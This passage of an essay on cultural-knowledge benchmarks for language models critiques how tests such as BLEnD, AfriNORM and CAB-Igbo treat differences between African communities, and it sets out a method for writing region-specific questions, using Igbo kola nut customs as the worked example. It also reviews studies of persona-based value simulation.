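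This is how a question about the main Thanksgiving dish could end up in the Northern Nigerian set, where Uzor and colleagues also found one about how people celebrate Halloween. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports the same problem for China, where the template produced a question about what people usually eat for Thanksgiving. It also objects that BLEnD's questions tend to call for generic statements, such as "people in Spain eat late". Such statements can be wrong for many people in a country even when they are broadly true of it.

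The effect on the scores is probably smaller than these examples suggest. Myung and colleagues dropped a question from the multiple-choice version if any annotator, from any country, marked it as not applicable to their culture, so one such mark would have been enough to remove a question about Thanksgiving. The short-answer version has a looser filter, which excludes a question when three or more annotators don't know the answer.

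Even so, the Northern Nigerian annotators answered "I don't know" about 1.9 times per question, the highest rate of all, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues found such answers more common on questions about sports and holidays, probably because some questions concerned events that people in a given place don't follow or celebrate. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which adds pictures to the test, has fewer questions about Northern Nigeria because of these "I don't know" answers.

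The strict filter tends to exclude institutions that only some societies have. If a single annotator in Greece marks a question about masquerades as not applicable, the filter removes it from the multiple-choice test for Nigeria too. The remaining questions cover things that all 16 places have in some form, such as school snacks, so the test can still show differences in what people eat for breakfast.

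BLEnD's two formats also treat disagreement among annotators differently. Suppose it had a set for Ghana, and four Akan annotators answered "mother" to the question about a child's lineage while one Ewe annotator answered "father". The short-answer format accepts any annotator's answer, so both would pass. The multiple-choice format accepts only the most popular answer, so only "mother" would pass. Neither result would show whether the model knew which answer belonged to which people.

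BLEnD's data could support a better approach because it includes the number of votes for each answer. The most popular answer received an average of only 3.2 votes out of five, so respondents often disagreed. But vote counts alone can't show whether a four-to-one split reflects a local custom or one person's habit. To tell these apart, the data would also need each respondent's home and ethnic group, linked to their vote.

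Including neighbouring regions also helps show where a model's wrong answers come from. BLEnD has separate sets for North and South Korea, and the researchers found that most of GPT-4's mistakes about the North were answers from a South Korean point of view. The test covers northern Nigeria but not the south, so a model that answered questions about Kano with what is true in Lagos would get the same score as one that knew nothing about Nigeria.

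### What the wrong answers reveal

AfriNORM records the kind of mistake a model makes. In one scenario, Ade is sitting when an elder enters the room and doesn't greet him. The correct answer is that Ade must greet first, because he is the junior. Another option lets him wait, since the person who comes in usually greets those already seated. The researchers obtained answers of this kind by removing the cultural details from a scenario and asking a mainstream chatbot. The last option forbids Ade to speak until the elder notices him. The researchers created this distractor, a wrong option meant to reveal a particular mistake, by mixing related customs with invented details.

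The Universal Commonsense Bias Score is the percentage of responses that choose the general answer. The Distractor Bias Score is the percentage that choose the invented custom.

| Model | Language | Correct | General answer | Invented custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | English | 98.46% | 0% | 1.54% |
| GPT-5 | Yoruba | 89.23% | 1.54% | 9.23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 95.38% | 3.08% | 1.54% |
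| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 89.23% | 3.08% | 7.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 85.94% | 9.23% | 4.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | 52.31% | 9.23% | 38.46% |

When the questions were in Yoruba, the models rarely chose answers based on general good manners and more often chose the invented custom. Llama chose the invented custom on 25 questions in Yoruba and three in English, but gave six general answers in each language. One explanation is that its Yoruba was good enough to identify an answer that sounded traditional, but not good enough to tell a real rule from a false one.

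Guessing among three options would give 33%, or about 22 correct answers out of 65. Llama got 34 right, or 52%, which Gali and colleagues wrongly describe as barely above random chance. Its score clearly reflects some knowledge or understanding. GPT-5's drop amounts to six questions, few enough for sampling error to matter.

The Distractor Bias Score can't measure flattening. A high score is evidence of confusion, but the distractors contain invented details, so choosing one doesn't mean that a model has applied an Igbo or Hausa rule to the Yoruba.

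AfriStereo tests whether a model has absorbed people's stereotypes about each other. Volunteers wrote down 1,163 stereotypes about gender, age, profession, ethnic group and religion, including some about named peoples such as the Luo, the Kikuyu and the Serer. Le Beux and colleagues paired stereotypes with opposite statements, used a language model to expand the collection to more than 5,000 pairs, and had people check them. They then measured which statement in each pair a model preferred. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotype about half the time.

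Nine of the eleven models, which date from 2019 to 2024, leaned significantly towards the stereotypes, with preference ratios between 0.63 and 0.78. The bias was most marked for age, profession and gender. Ethnicity isn't among these categories, perhaps because the models are less biased about it, or perhaps only because their training data included too little about the Serer for them to learn the stereotypes. A knowledge test about the same peoples would help to decide between these explanations.

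The test itself flattened some distinctions when the answers were processed. Software grouped similar traits together, and one cluster combines "powerful", "strong faith", "mentally strong" and "strong headed", although calling a woman strong-headed is different from praising her faith. The French answers from Senegal were also translated into English before the grouping, and the researchers didn't systematically translate them back to check for changes in meaning.

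### Treating a few people as a whole culture

These problems are not unique to tests about Africa. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 well-known cultural benchmarks from the standpoint of anthropology. It criticises designers for treating countries as cultures and for using a handful of annotators to represent a whole group. It also objects to majority votes that set one correct answer where people still disagree, rating scales that oversimplify moral judgements, questions without social context, and a heavy reliance on people who are online.

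Their summary table marks six tests for using the nation as a stand-in for culture and 16 for treating a few annotators as representatives. BLEnD is in both groups. A narrower label fixes only the first fault, because a "Nigeria" score renamed "Igbo" would still be based on the same few people.

The counts don't show how common the faults are in the field, because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and describe the article as a position paper. Some of their marks are also debatable. In the table, they fault BLEnD for relying on online platforms, which is fair for the countries where it used a crowdsourcing site but less so for Northern Nigeria. Elsewhere they praise BLEnD for drawing on local communities.

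They recommend that designers keep nationality as one layer among several and ask communities which of their disagreements matter. They also want social scientists to help run the work from the start, and annotators to record the reasons for their answers. This takes time and money, and tests with stories and explanations are harder to score than tests with one-word answers. The extra work is easiest to justify for customs such as inheritance, which can differ between neighbouring towns.

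### Why software can't simply mine old ethnographies

Anthropologists have already described thousands of communities, so a benchmark designer might hope to have a language model write questions from their books instead of interviewing people. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this task in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*. They gave seven models 567 passages about rituals from 73 cultures and asked about 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, how long it lasted and whether people danced in time with each other.

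F1 scores measure how closely the models' answers matched those of human experts. The score combines the share of real features a model finds with the share of its claims that are right, and a perfect score is 1. For example, if a passage had 20 features and a model listed 30, ten of them correctly, its F1 would be 0.4. The best model scored about that on the main set of 115 features, where average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

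The models did better on things that ethnographers state outright, such as dancing or the purpose of a ceremony, and worse on anything that needed interpretation. They also scored lower on longer passages. The two experts who separately coded six of the features agreed almost perfectly about singing in unison, but even they often disagreed about less specific kinds of coordinated movement. The best model matched the experts' level of agreement on dancing, but all the models fell short of it on singing.

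The direction of the errors is the most worrying part for a test designer. The human coders tended to leave out features that were present, while most of the models tended to report features that weren't. A question bank made this way would contain customs that no ethnographer had described. Taking a vote among several models might not help much, because the models agreed with each other far less than the two experts did.

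The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, and stronger ones may do better. A descent rule is also easier to find in a text than a participant's state of mind. But even a model that read perfectly would repeat the books' mistakes. It would learn from Southall's *Alur Society* that the river people were "lowland Alur", and from Ottenberg who controlled the land in Afikpo two generations ago. It would be sensible to have a model find the passages about inheritance, have a person read them, and then take the questions to the community.

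### A procedure for choosing and recording sources

The designer should decide which communities to include before looking for respondents. For a test about Igbo inheritance, that might mean Ohafia, Afikpo and two patrilineal towns. Advertising online for "Igbo speakers" would mostly bring in city people with good English, and perhaps nobody from Ohafia. Local schools, churches, market associations and radio stations can reach others. Using several of these is safer, because a pastor's contacts may all share the pastor's view of the old customs. Interviewers should work in the local language and accept spoken answers, so that older people who don't read or write English can take part.

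Each answer needs a record of where the respondent grew up and lives now, their dialect, the people or peoples they name as their own, their age, gender and religion, and the date. In a small village these details could identify someone, so the published version may have to give only an age range or a district. The designer should keep the full record privately, because nobody can later recover a dialect from a file that contains only "Igbo, female, 30–40".

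People should answer separately before discussing their answers. If they disagree, the interviewer can ask whether there is a town or family in which the other answer would be right. The reply may expose a misunderstanding or reveal a local rule the designer didn't know. The original answers should stay in the file, including every "I don't know" and "we don't do that here".

Pooling answers from different towns can hide how the towns differ, as an invented example shows. Ten people in one town and ten in another say who should speak first at a betrothal. In the first town, all ten name the groom's uncle. In the second, four name the uncle and six name the groom's father.

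| | Groom's uncle | Groom's father |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 10 | 0 |
| Second town | 4 | 6 |
| Both together | 14 | 6 |

Across the two towns, 70% name the uncle. Acquaye and colleagues required three-quarters to agree in their Ghanaian test, so under their rule the question would be dropped. If the designer records each person's town, they can keep the question for the first town, where the answer is clear, and return to the second to find out why people disagree. The reason may be clan, church or age, or the custom may be changing.

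The name of the score should then describe the people whose knowledge the test uses. BLEnD's result for Northern Nigeria would become "everyday life according to five Hausa speakers from Northern Nigeria", with their towns if the researchers can publish them. AfriNORM's would be "Yoruba norms, as local experts describe them". From these names, unlike "African cultures", a clinic in Sokoto or Ho could tell whether the test included anyone like its patients.

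Averaging scores across groups does not justify giving the result a broader label. In Gemini's overall Afri-MCQA score of 79%, the Tigrinya questions from Eritrea count as much as the Hausa ones, although Hausa has more than eight times as many speakers, and the Ewe are not represented. Weighting by population would correct the imbalance between Tigrinya and Hausa but not the omission of the Ewe. Somebody has to ask the Ewe about their customs before a designer can label a customs score "Ghana".

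## Writing questions whose right answers differ between communities

A designer who has collected answers from each community separately still needs questions that a model can pass only by telling those communities apart. CAB-Igbo, the Igbo test that Uzor and colleagues built, has many of the necessary parts. Each wrong option has a label for the mistake it represents. Some prompts also tell the model to answer as a person from one of two Igbo states, but every question has the same right answer in both.

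### What the wrong options in CAB-Igbo can reveal

The 296 questions cover food (73), festivals and religion (67), family and kinship (58), proverbs (38), social customs (35) and funerals (25). One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Kola nuts are bitter seeds that Igbo hosts share with guests, and people read meaning into the number of lobes.

Each multiple-choice question has one correct option and three distractors. The question writers gave every distractor one of four labels:

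| Kind of distractor | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Explains the custom through Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | Gives the surface of the custom without its meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Puts a Yoruba or Hausa custom in place of the Igbo one | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | Replaces the Igbo meaning with a broad African stereotype | 166 |

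The last two kinds could measure flattening directly. A model that often chose the Yoruba or Hausa custom would be confusing Nigerian peoples with each other, and one that often chose the pan-African option would be treating Africa as one culture. Uzor and colleagues count the distractors of each kind but don't report how often the models chose them. A fair comparison would divide the number of times a model chose each kind by the number of times that kind appeared. If a model chose 20 Western defaults and 20 pan-African generalisations, it would have chosen 7% of the Western defaults it was shown and 12% of the pan-African generalisations.

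In English there would be few errors to count, because seven of the eight models chose the right option at least 96% of the time. They included Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. (The eighth, GPT-OSS 20B, left most of its answers blank because it ran out of space while reasoning.) These scores suggest that many distractors were too easy to reject. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources by extended family first and by nuclear family second. Its Western distractor is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard of the Igbo could guess that this isn't a traditional proverb's meaning.

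The models made more mistakes when the questions were in Igbo, but those mistakes are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 99% to 46% when both the instructions and the questions were in Igbo. A model may pick a Hausa custom because it can't follow the question, so its choice may not reflect anything it has learned about the Hausa.

### Why equal scores for Imo and Ebonyi are not evidence of ignorance

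To compare the states, Uzor and colleagues described five people: a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widow and a professor. They placed each in Imo and then in Ebonyi, making ten persona prompts. In the prompts, they told the models to answer based on how people in that state understand Igbo life, and not to "default to generalised Nigerian or African responses".

The state made almost no difference to the scores, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points across all eight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.2% as someone from Imo and 98.3% as someone from Ebonyi, and GPT-4o mini scored 93.5% and 93.2%. Uzor and colleagues had expected a model with regional knowledge to do clearly better as someone from Imo, whose speech is better represented online. They concluded that the models treated the state names as "empty markers".

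That conclusion doesn't follow, because the correct option was the same for both states, as they acknowledge in the same passage. A model with complete knowledge of customs in Imo and Ebonyi would choose the same option under both personas, so its gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero for a model whose answers didn't depend on the state names. Even a large gap would not have been a sign of regional knowledge. A model that scored 95% for Imo and 75% for Ebonyi would have changed correct answers to incorrect ones when given the Ebonyi persona, which is closer to exaggeration.

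The shared answers were deliberate. The guidelines required writers to give each question one defensible answer and to avoid "regional variation that produces multiple valid answers". This is a sensible rule for a test of what the Igbo have in common. A test of regional knowledge could use the existing questions as controls and add new ones with a separate answer for each state.

The personas affected some scores, but in much the same way for both states. Llama 3.1 8B gained about ten points on average when it had a persona, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model with extra training on African languages, lost more than five. Adding a description of a person can therefore change a score, whatever place the description names. A designer should compare prompts that differ only in the place they name, not prompts with and without a persona. Leaving the persona out and naming the place in the question is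 simpler still.

### Choosing the right answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues also asked the models 59 of the questions without answer options, requesting explanations of two to four sentences. They used English and Igbo prompts, which gave 177 answers for nearly every model, and a native-speaking linguist rated the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had chosen the right option 97.2% of the time on the same 59 questions, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. No model except Gemini gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

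The gap is even wider than on Afri-MCQA, but its exact size is uncertain because it depends on one person's ratings. The linguist scored accuracy as 0 (completely wrong, invented or blank), 1 (partly accurate or superficial) or 2, and had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. The published averages imply that 46 of Gemini's 177 answers received a 2, only two received a 1, and 129 received a 0. A model that nearly always recognises the right answer should be partly right more than twice in 177 attempts. A second rater could have shown whether Gemini's explanations were that bad or the linguist was unusually strict.

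Some questions also made less sense without their answer options. One sample question asks which "of the following criteria" defines a good death in Igbo tradition. The open-ended version keeps that wording but lists no criteria, so a model has to guess what kind of criterion the writer meant.

Gemini's explanations were more accurate in Igbo than in English, averaging 0.78 out of 2 when everything was in Igbo and 0.24 when everything was in English. On most of the African tests described earlier, by contrast, models did worse in African languages. A designer who tested Gemini only in English would have underestimated it.

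Other research also suggests that models recognize more than they can recall. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, asked 18 open models about figures from ten mythologies, such as each tradition's supreme sky god. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time but produced it unaided only 26% of the time. Guessing explains little of the gap, because a random choice among ten names is right only 10% of the time. The answers were proper names, so scoring them didn't require judging explanations. None of the ten mythologies came from sub-Saharan Africa. *TALES* (2025) reports a similar problem in longer writing. On average, models answered 77% of questions about Indian culture correctly, yet made mistakes about the same facts when writing stories.

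Answers to open-ended questions are harder to mark, however. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), an international comparison of models on everyday knowledge, warns that an answer key can rarely list every valid wording, especially in languages where words take many forms. Using both formats makes sense because multiple-choice questions can show whether a model can tell two communities apart when it sees both customs, while open-ended questions can show whether it does so unprompted.

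The low scores for explanations may not apply to current models, because all eight models in the Igbo study are well behind the best of late 2026. In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on cultural reasoning in 20 countries. GPT-4o mini scored 67%, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 86.5%. Newer models may also explain Igbo customs better, but a test with one answer for all Igbo communities can't show whether they know where those customs differ.

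The open-ended part of the Igbo study didn't use personas, so it can't settle that question either.

### Separate answer keys for five regions of India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built a test whose correct answers can differ between regions of a country. They divided India into North, South, East, West and Central and made a separate answer key for each.

The researchers began with eight areas of everyday life, taken from a list of topics that anthropologists use to organise descriptions of cultures. They used GPT-4 to generate narrower topics, chose 39 of them, and wrote a few sample questions for each. They then used GPT-4 to draft more questions in the same style. After they removed ambiguous or repetitive ones, 611 remained.

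Five people from each region, recruited through the online recruitment site Prolific, answered all 611 questions in their own words. Each had spent most of their life in that region. If at least four of the five described the same practice, it became the region's answer. Otherwise the region had no answer for that question. This left 515 questions with an answer from at least one region.

One question was about the most common gift for new parents. The agreed answer was jewellery in North India, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in Central India.

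For 132 questions, people within each of the five regions agreed on an answer, and for 52 of those (39.4%) the answer was the same in every region. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. They probably overstate the differences, because they counted partial overlaps as disagreement, such as when people in one region said "silk" and people in another said "silk and cotton" about fabrics for celebrations. The survey also had 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or roughly 14 to 46 hours per person, so someone who wrote only "silk" may have been too tired to list other fabrics.

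The researchers first had GPT-4o compare the regions' answers, then checked every case themselves. They overturned 636 of its comparisons between pairs of regions (29%), and in 634 of these GPT-4o had judged that the answers agreed when the researchers decided they didn't. GPT-4o did this at least partly because it was instructed to count any overlap as agreement. Designers who let a model merge similar answers should check that it hasn't merged answers that differ.

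#### Why half marks can hide flattening

In the main test, the researchers put the region's name at the start of each question and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a one-sentence answer. An automated judge gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. The models' overall scores ranged from 49.5% to 52.6%, but only 13.4% to 20.9% of their answers were fully correct.

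The low share of fully correct answers partly reflects a strict marking rule. If a model added a detail that was missing from the key, the judge had to mark the answer partly correct, even if the detail was true. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost marks for adding such details. One question asked what ornaments men in Central India wear every day, and the key listed only rings. A model that mentioned a chain, a watch and sometimes a ring got half a point. Many such answers may be true of the region.

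The overall score has the opposite weakness, since a model can earn half marks without knowing anything about the regions. For example, it could answer "jewellery, clothes or sweets" to the question about new parents, whichever region the question names. That list contains at least part of the key for North, East, West and Central India, so it would get half a point in each. A model that answered every question with such a list could score close to 50%, about what all eight models scored. Their real answers were more varied than that, but the score alone can't rule out flattening. A better measure would take pairs of regions with different keys and check whether the model's answer changes in the right direction.

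#### Finding a model's default region

A second task tested flattening more directly. Madhusudan and colleagues took 79 questions that had at least three distinct regional answers and offered those answers as options without naming the regions. The models chose Central Indian answers 37% more often than random choice would predict, North Indian answers 21% more often, and West Indian answers 27% less often.

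This helps show which region a model treats as typical of the whole country. A default isn't always a mistake, since a practice that most Indians follow is a reasonable answer to a question about India. It becomes a problem when the model also gives it for a region where people do something else, and testing for that requires the version of the question that names the region.

### What would carry over to African countries

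Madhusudan and colleagues outline a version of their test for China and say Nigeria needs one too. A Nigerian version could keep the answers in people's own words, the separate answer keys and the unlabelled options. The unlabelled questions might show, for example, whether a model treats a "Nigerian wedding" as a Yoruba one.

Five large regions would be too coarse for some subjects. An answer key for "south-eastern Nigeria" would group matrilineal Ohafia with its patrilineal neighbours. Madhusudan and colleagues note the same problem in their own regions, since their South India includes speakers of Malayalam, Tamil, Kannada and Telugu with different foods and festivals. They also warn that recruiting through Prolific favours people who speak English and spend time online.

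East India had no agreed answer for 46% of the 515 questions. The researchers attribute this to greater diversity within the region. As in the betrothal example, a designer should ask such questions again town by town before dropping them.

The Indian results also suggest which subjects to start with. All five regions agreed on 12 of the 53 questions about traffic and transport, but on only 2 of the 109 about festivals and rituals. If African countries are similar, interviews about ceremonies will each reveal more local differences than interviews about transport. The Indian test did not cover marriage, family and law as separate subjects, and an African test that aims to help people with inheritance or bride price would have to add them.

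### Building a question about who breaks the kola nut

In an Igbo kola nut ceremony, the host presents the nut, someone prays over it, someone breaks it into its lobes, and the people present share the pieces. According to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, the oldest person present usually performs the ritual, but in some communities the youngest male breaks the nut after the oldest person has prayed. A question about who breaks the nut could therefore have different right answers in different communities.

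**Choosing the places.** According to The Guardian Nigeria's *The Unique Presentation of Icho Oji (Kola Nut) in Awkunanaw, Enugu State*, the task belongs to the youngest of the community's sons in Awkunanaw. Awkunanaw can be the first place, and the second should be a town where the oldest man both prays and breaks the nut. Local research can help find one. For instance, Ilechukwu and a colleague at Nnamdi Azikiwe University studied kola nut breaking at the general meeting of a town called Umuchu, including what determines who does it. The second town in the example below is invented.

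Another possible question, whether a woman may break the nut, would be harder to match between places. In Vanguard's *Why women don't break kolanut in Igboland* (2025), one leader says that a woman should never do it, while the traditional ruler of Obosi says that in the Igbo-speaking part of Delta State, women with titles such as Omu can. A question that only says "a woman" would leave out her title, which the answer depends on, but a question about the Omu would make no sense in a town without that title.

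**Writing the answer keys.** Answers drawn from newspaper reports need to be checked locally. The Guardian Nigeria ranks the villages of Awkunanaw by seniority just before it gives the rule, so "youngest son" may mean a man from the most junior village rather than the youngest man present. Someone who copied the phrase into an answer key without asking could mark correct answers wrong. The designer should interview several people in each place separately and ask both what the rule is and who broke the nut at the last meeting they attended. This example assumes that people in Awkunanaw confirm the village reading and that people in the second town name the oldest man.

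**Matching the wording.** Both places get the same question, with only the name changed: "At a general meeting in ___, someone has just prayed over the kola nut. By custom, who breaks it?" The options are also the same:

- the oldest man present
- a man from the most junior village
- the youngest man present
- it varies

Elsetohy and colleagues used this method on a larger scale. They wrote 100 question templates and had local people in 20 countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa, fill in the blanks. The local writers could skip a template that didn't apply to their country. The designer of the kola nut question should likewise check that it applies to the second town. If that town doesn't rank its villages, the option about the most junior village would be easy to rule out there, and the designer should find a different town.

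**Writing the wrong options.** The three specific answers are all real customs somewhere, or at least plausible readings of reports about them, so nobody can reject one just because it sounds foreign, as they could with the proverb question in CAB-Igbo. For *IndoCulture*, Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) gave similar instructions to local writers in eleven Indonesian provinces. Each distractor had to be wrong for the writer's own province but could be right in another region.

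Wrong options of this kind also make errors informative. In the mythology study by Chelombitko and colleagues, all ten options were figures with the same role in different traditions. When models got a Roman figure wrong, they chose its Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong options. A test built the same way for Nigerian peoples could show which people's customs a model wrongly attributes to another.

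**Questions where "it varies" is correct.** A third version of the question asks about "an Igbo town" without naming it, so the correct answer is "it varies." A test should include enough questions like this that models lose points for always sounding certain, but not so many that a model can score well by never giving a specific answer.

"It varies" can also be correct for a named town. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which compared models' and people's judgements about social norms, found that people agreed least when judging situations in their own country. Familiarity seems to make people aware of exceptions. If people in the second town were evenly split between the oldest man and the host, "it varies" would be the correct answer for that town, and the designer should keep the question.

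The test also needs a control question, whose answer is the same in both places. It could reuse the same four options and ask who prays over the kola nut. In BusinessDay's account, this is the oldest person even in communities where the youngest male breaks the nut, but interviews would have to confirm that this holds in both places. Another option is to ask what hosts present to visitors, since Udechukwu's *Ọjị* describes the presentation of kola nut as a "pan-Igbo phenomenon". That question is probably too easy, because a model could answer "kola nut" just from seeing the word "Igbo".

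### How different models would answer

The next table shows the answers that four imaginary models might give. The last one is guessing, so its answers are only one possibility.

| Question | Correct answer | Model that knows | Model that flattens | Model that exaggerates | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the nut in Awkunanaw? | Junior village | Junior village | Oldest | Junior village | Youngest |
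| Who breaks it in the second town? | Oldest | Oldest | Oldest | Oldest | It varies |
| Who breaks it in an Igbo town? | It varies | It varies | Oldest | It varies | Oldest |
| Who prays in Awkunanaw? | Oldest | Oldest | Oldest | Junior village | Oldest |
| Who prays in the second town? | Oldest | Oldest | Oldest | Oldest | Junior village |
| Correct answers | | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The flattening model gets three out of five questions right by giving the same answer every time. A reader who saw only the 60% total might mistake it for partial knowledge of local customs. The two questions about breaking the nut in a named place should count as a pair, with credit only if both answers are right. The flattening model then gets no credit for the pair, and a model that guesses among four options gets credit once in 16 attempts on average.

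Elsetohy and colleagues found that such pairing can lower scores substantially. They turned each multiple-choice question into a true statement and a false one. Models judged 65.8% of single statements correctly on average, but judged both statements in a pair correctly only 36.6% of the time. A model that calls everything true gets half the single statements right and none of the pairs, as does a model that gives one town's answer for two towns whose right answers differ.

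The control questions about prayer identify the model that exaggerates differences between communities. It correctly answers that Awkunanaw has its own rule for breaking the nut, but wrongly describes everything else about the ceremony as different there too. Without the control questions, its answers would look the same as those of the accurate model.

Answering both questions in the pair correctly is limited evidence that a model knows about the second town. The oldest man is also the usual answer for the Igbo as a whole, so a model with no information about the town could get it right by giving that answer. Only the answer about Awkunanaw requires local knowledge. The designer should add a pair about another custom, one where the second town is the exception and Awkunanaw follows the usual pattern.

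With more pairs, the models become easier to tell apart. Suppose there are 20 pairs, and in each pair the usual Igbo answer is right for exactly one of the two towns. A flattening model would get half of the questions right but no complete pairs. A guessing model would get about a quarter of the questions right and about one complete pair. A model that knew both customs but attached each to the wrong town would get every question wrong. That score is worse than guessing, which would suggest that the model had learned about the difference.

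A model that always answers "it varies" would get only one of the five questions right, fewer than the flattening model. But someone about to attend a ceremony in Awkunanaw would find "it varies, so ask your hosts" much more useful than a confident wrong answer. So the designer should report how often a model answers "it varies" for a named place, separately from its other mistakes.

Each question should go into a new conversation, because a model that sees the Awkunanaw question and the second town's question together may infer that their answers are supposed to differ. The order of the options should also change between runs. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled theirs, four of the eight models scored significantly lower, so part of those models' original scores had depended on position. Repeated runs also help separate flattening from guessing, because a flattening model will keep choosing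 "the oldest man" wherever that option appears, while a guessing model's choices will change.

The open-ended version is "By custom, who breaks the kola nut at a general meeting in Awkunanaw?" A model might reply that the oldest man usually does, although in some communities the youngest man does it. This is accurate about the Igbo in general, but it doesn't answer the question about Awkunanaw. Under the Indian marking scheme, it could get half a point or none, depending on how the judge read it. Recording it as "correct for the Igbo, not for this town" would be more informative. An answer that names the junior village and adds a true detail about the prayer should get full marks.

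## Testing values: do models erase group differences or exaggerate them?

The question of whether women should be able to lead as men do has no right answer, unlike the question of who breaks the kola nut in Awkunanaw. A value test therefore compares the percentage of real people who hold each view with the percentage a model produces when it answers for them. Some researchers making this comparison conclude that models erase differences between people, while others conclude that models exaggerate them.

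### How a persona test of values works

The test designer starts with a survey question that people have already answered, such as one about women as leaders, and calculates what percentage of Akan and Ewe respondents chose each option. The designer then gives the model the same question with a persona prompt, for example "You are a 34-year-old Ewe woman from Ho, in Ghana." Each prompt produces one answer, so the designer needs a way to get a distribution of answers. Some researchers write a persona for each survey respondent and count the replies. Others ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can also read the probability it assigns to each option.

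How researchers collect a model's answers makes a large difference. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions came much closer to people's answers when they stated percentages than when the researchers read off the models' probabilities. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared stated percentages with single answers, scoring the distance between the model's spread of answers and the human one from 0 (identical) to 1. On World Values Survey questions, three of the four models scored 0.27 to 0.38 with single answers and less than 0.05 with percentages.

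The designer should use both sets of percentages to check the variety within each group and, separately, the distance between groups. If 60% of real Akan respondents support a proposal but 98% of Akan personas do, the model has removed nearly all the disagreement among the Akan. If real support is 60% among the Akan and 40% among the Ewe, a model that gives 50% for both flattens the difference, and one that gives 90% and 10% exaggerates it. Confusingly, many researchers also use "flattening" to mean a lack of variety within one group.

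### Too little variety inside a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) use the word this way in *Large language models that replace human participants*. In July and August 2023 they gave four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, personas for 16 American identities such as "Black woman", "Generation Z" and "person with impaired vision". They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The nine questions were open-ended and covered subjects such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America.

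The researchers measured variety in several ways, including how much pairs of responses differed and how many distinct positions appeared in 100 responses. The simulated members of a group resembled each other more than the real members did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made the simulated members more varied, but still less varied than the real ones.

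Wang and colleagues blame training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so less common views within a group tend to drop out. They point out that this can erase the difference between Black women and White women within the group "women". A lack of variety within a group can therefore erase differences between its subgroups. For example, if every "Nigerian" persona gives the same answer, the Igbo and Hausa personas among them can't differ.

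The other finding was misportrayal, in which a model's answers for a group are closer to outsiders' imitations of its members than to what members say about themselves. The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, and compared the model's answers with both sets. On questions about living with an identity, the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for a White person. One GPT-4 persona with impaired vision, asked about immigration, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suspect that misportrayal happens to groups whom outsiders mention by name more often than members do.

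The same could easily happen to small African peoples. If most of the English text that names the Jonam comes from officials and anthropologists, a model answering as a Jonam person may repeat what outsiders think Jonam opinions are. Nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues included no African groups.

The four models are now old, but later ones show a similar tendency. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit shrank as human disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the originals. They explain that tuning pushes a model towards a single preferred answer, which makes it worse at predicting an even split.

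Measures of variety describe one group at a time, so they can't show whether a model makes two groups too similar or too different.

### Too much difference between groups

Chen and colleagues tested two Claude and two Llama models on questions from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each prompt described a respondent by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The researchers then measured how well each characteristic predicted the answers of real people and of the simulated respondents.

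Their measure, η² (eta squared), is another between-group share, and for a yes-or-no question it equals FST. The "stereotyping index" is a simple difference:

index = η² in the model − η² among real people

An index of 0 means that group membership matters as much in the model as in reality. A positive index means that it matters more in the model, and a negative index means that it matters less.

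Among real Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the models, they explained 60 to 69%, which gives an index of at least 0.5. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models. Larger models were no better than smaller ones.

These are extreme cases. The median index for each model and prompt type was between 0.03 and 0.14, excluding one combination in which 85% of the model's answers were unusable. But most real between-group shares are only a few per cent, so even an index of 0.05 can mean that a model doubles the influence of group membership.

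The personas also predicted individuals badly. On the World Values Survey, models giving single answers matched 17% to 25% of people's choices. Chen and colleagues compared this with a lookup table that gave the most common answer among other real people of the same country, education and age group. The table was right 39% of the time.

#### How much of the exaggeration comes from the test

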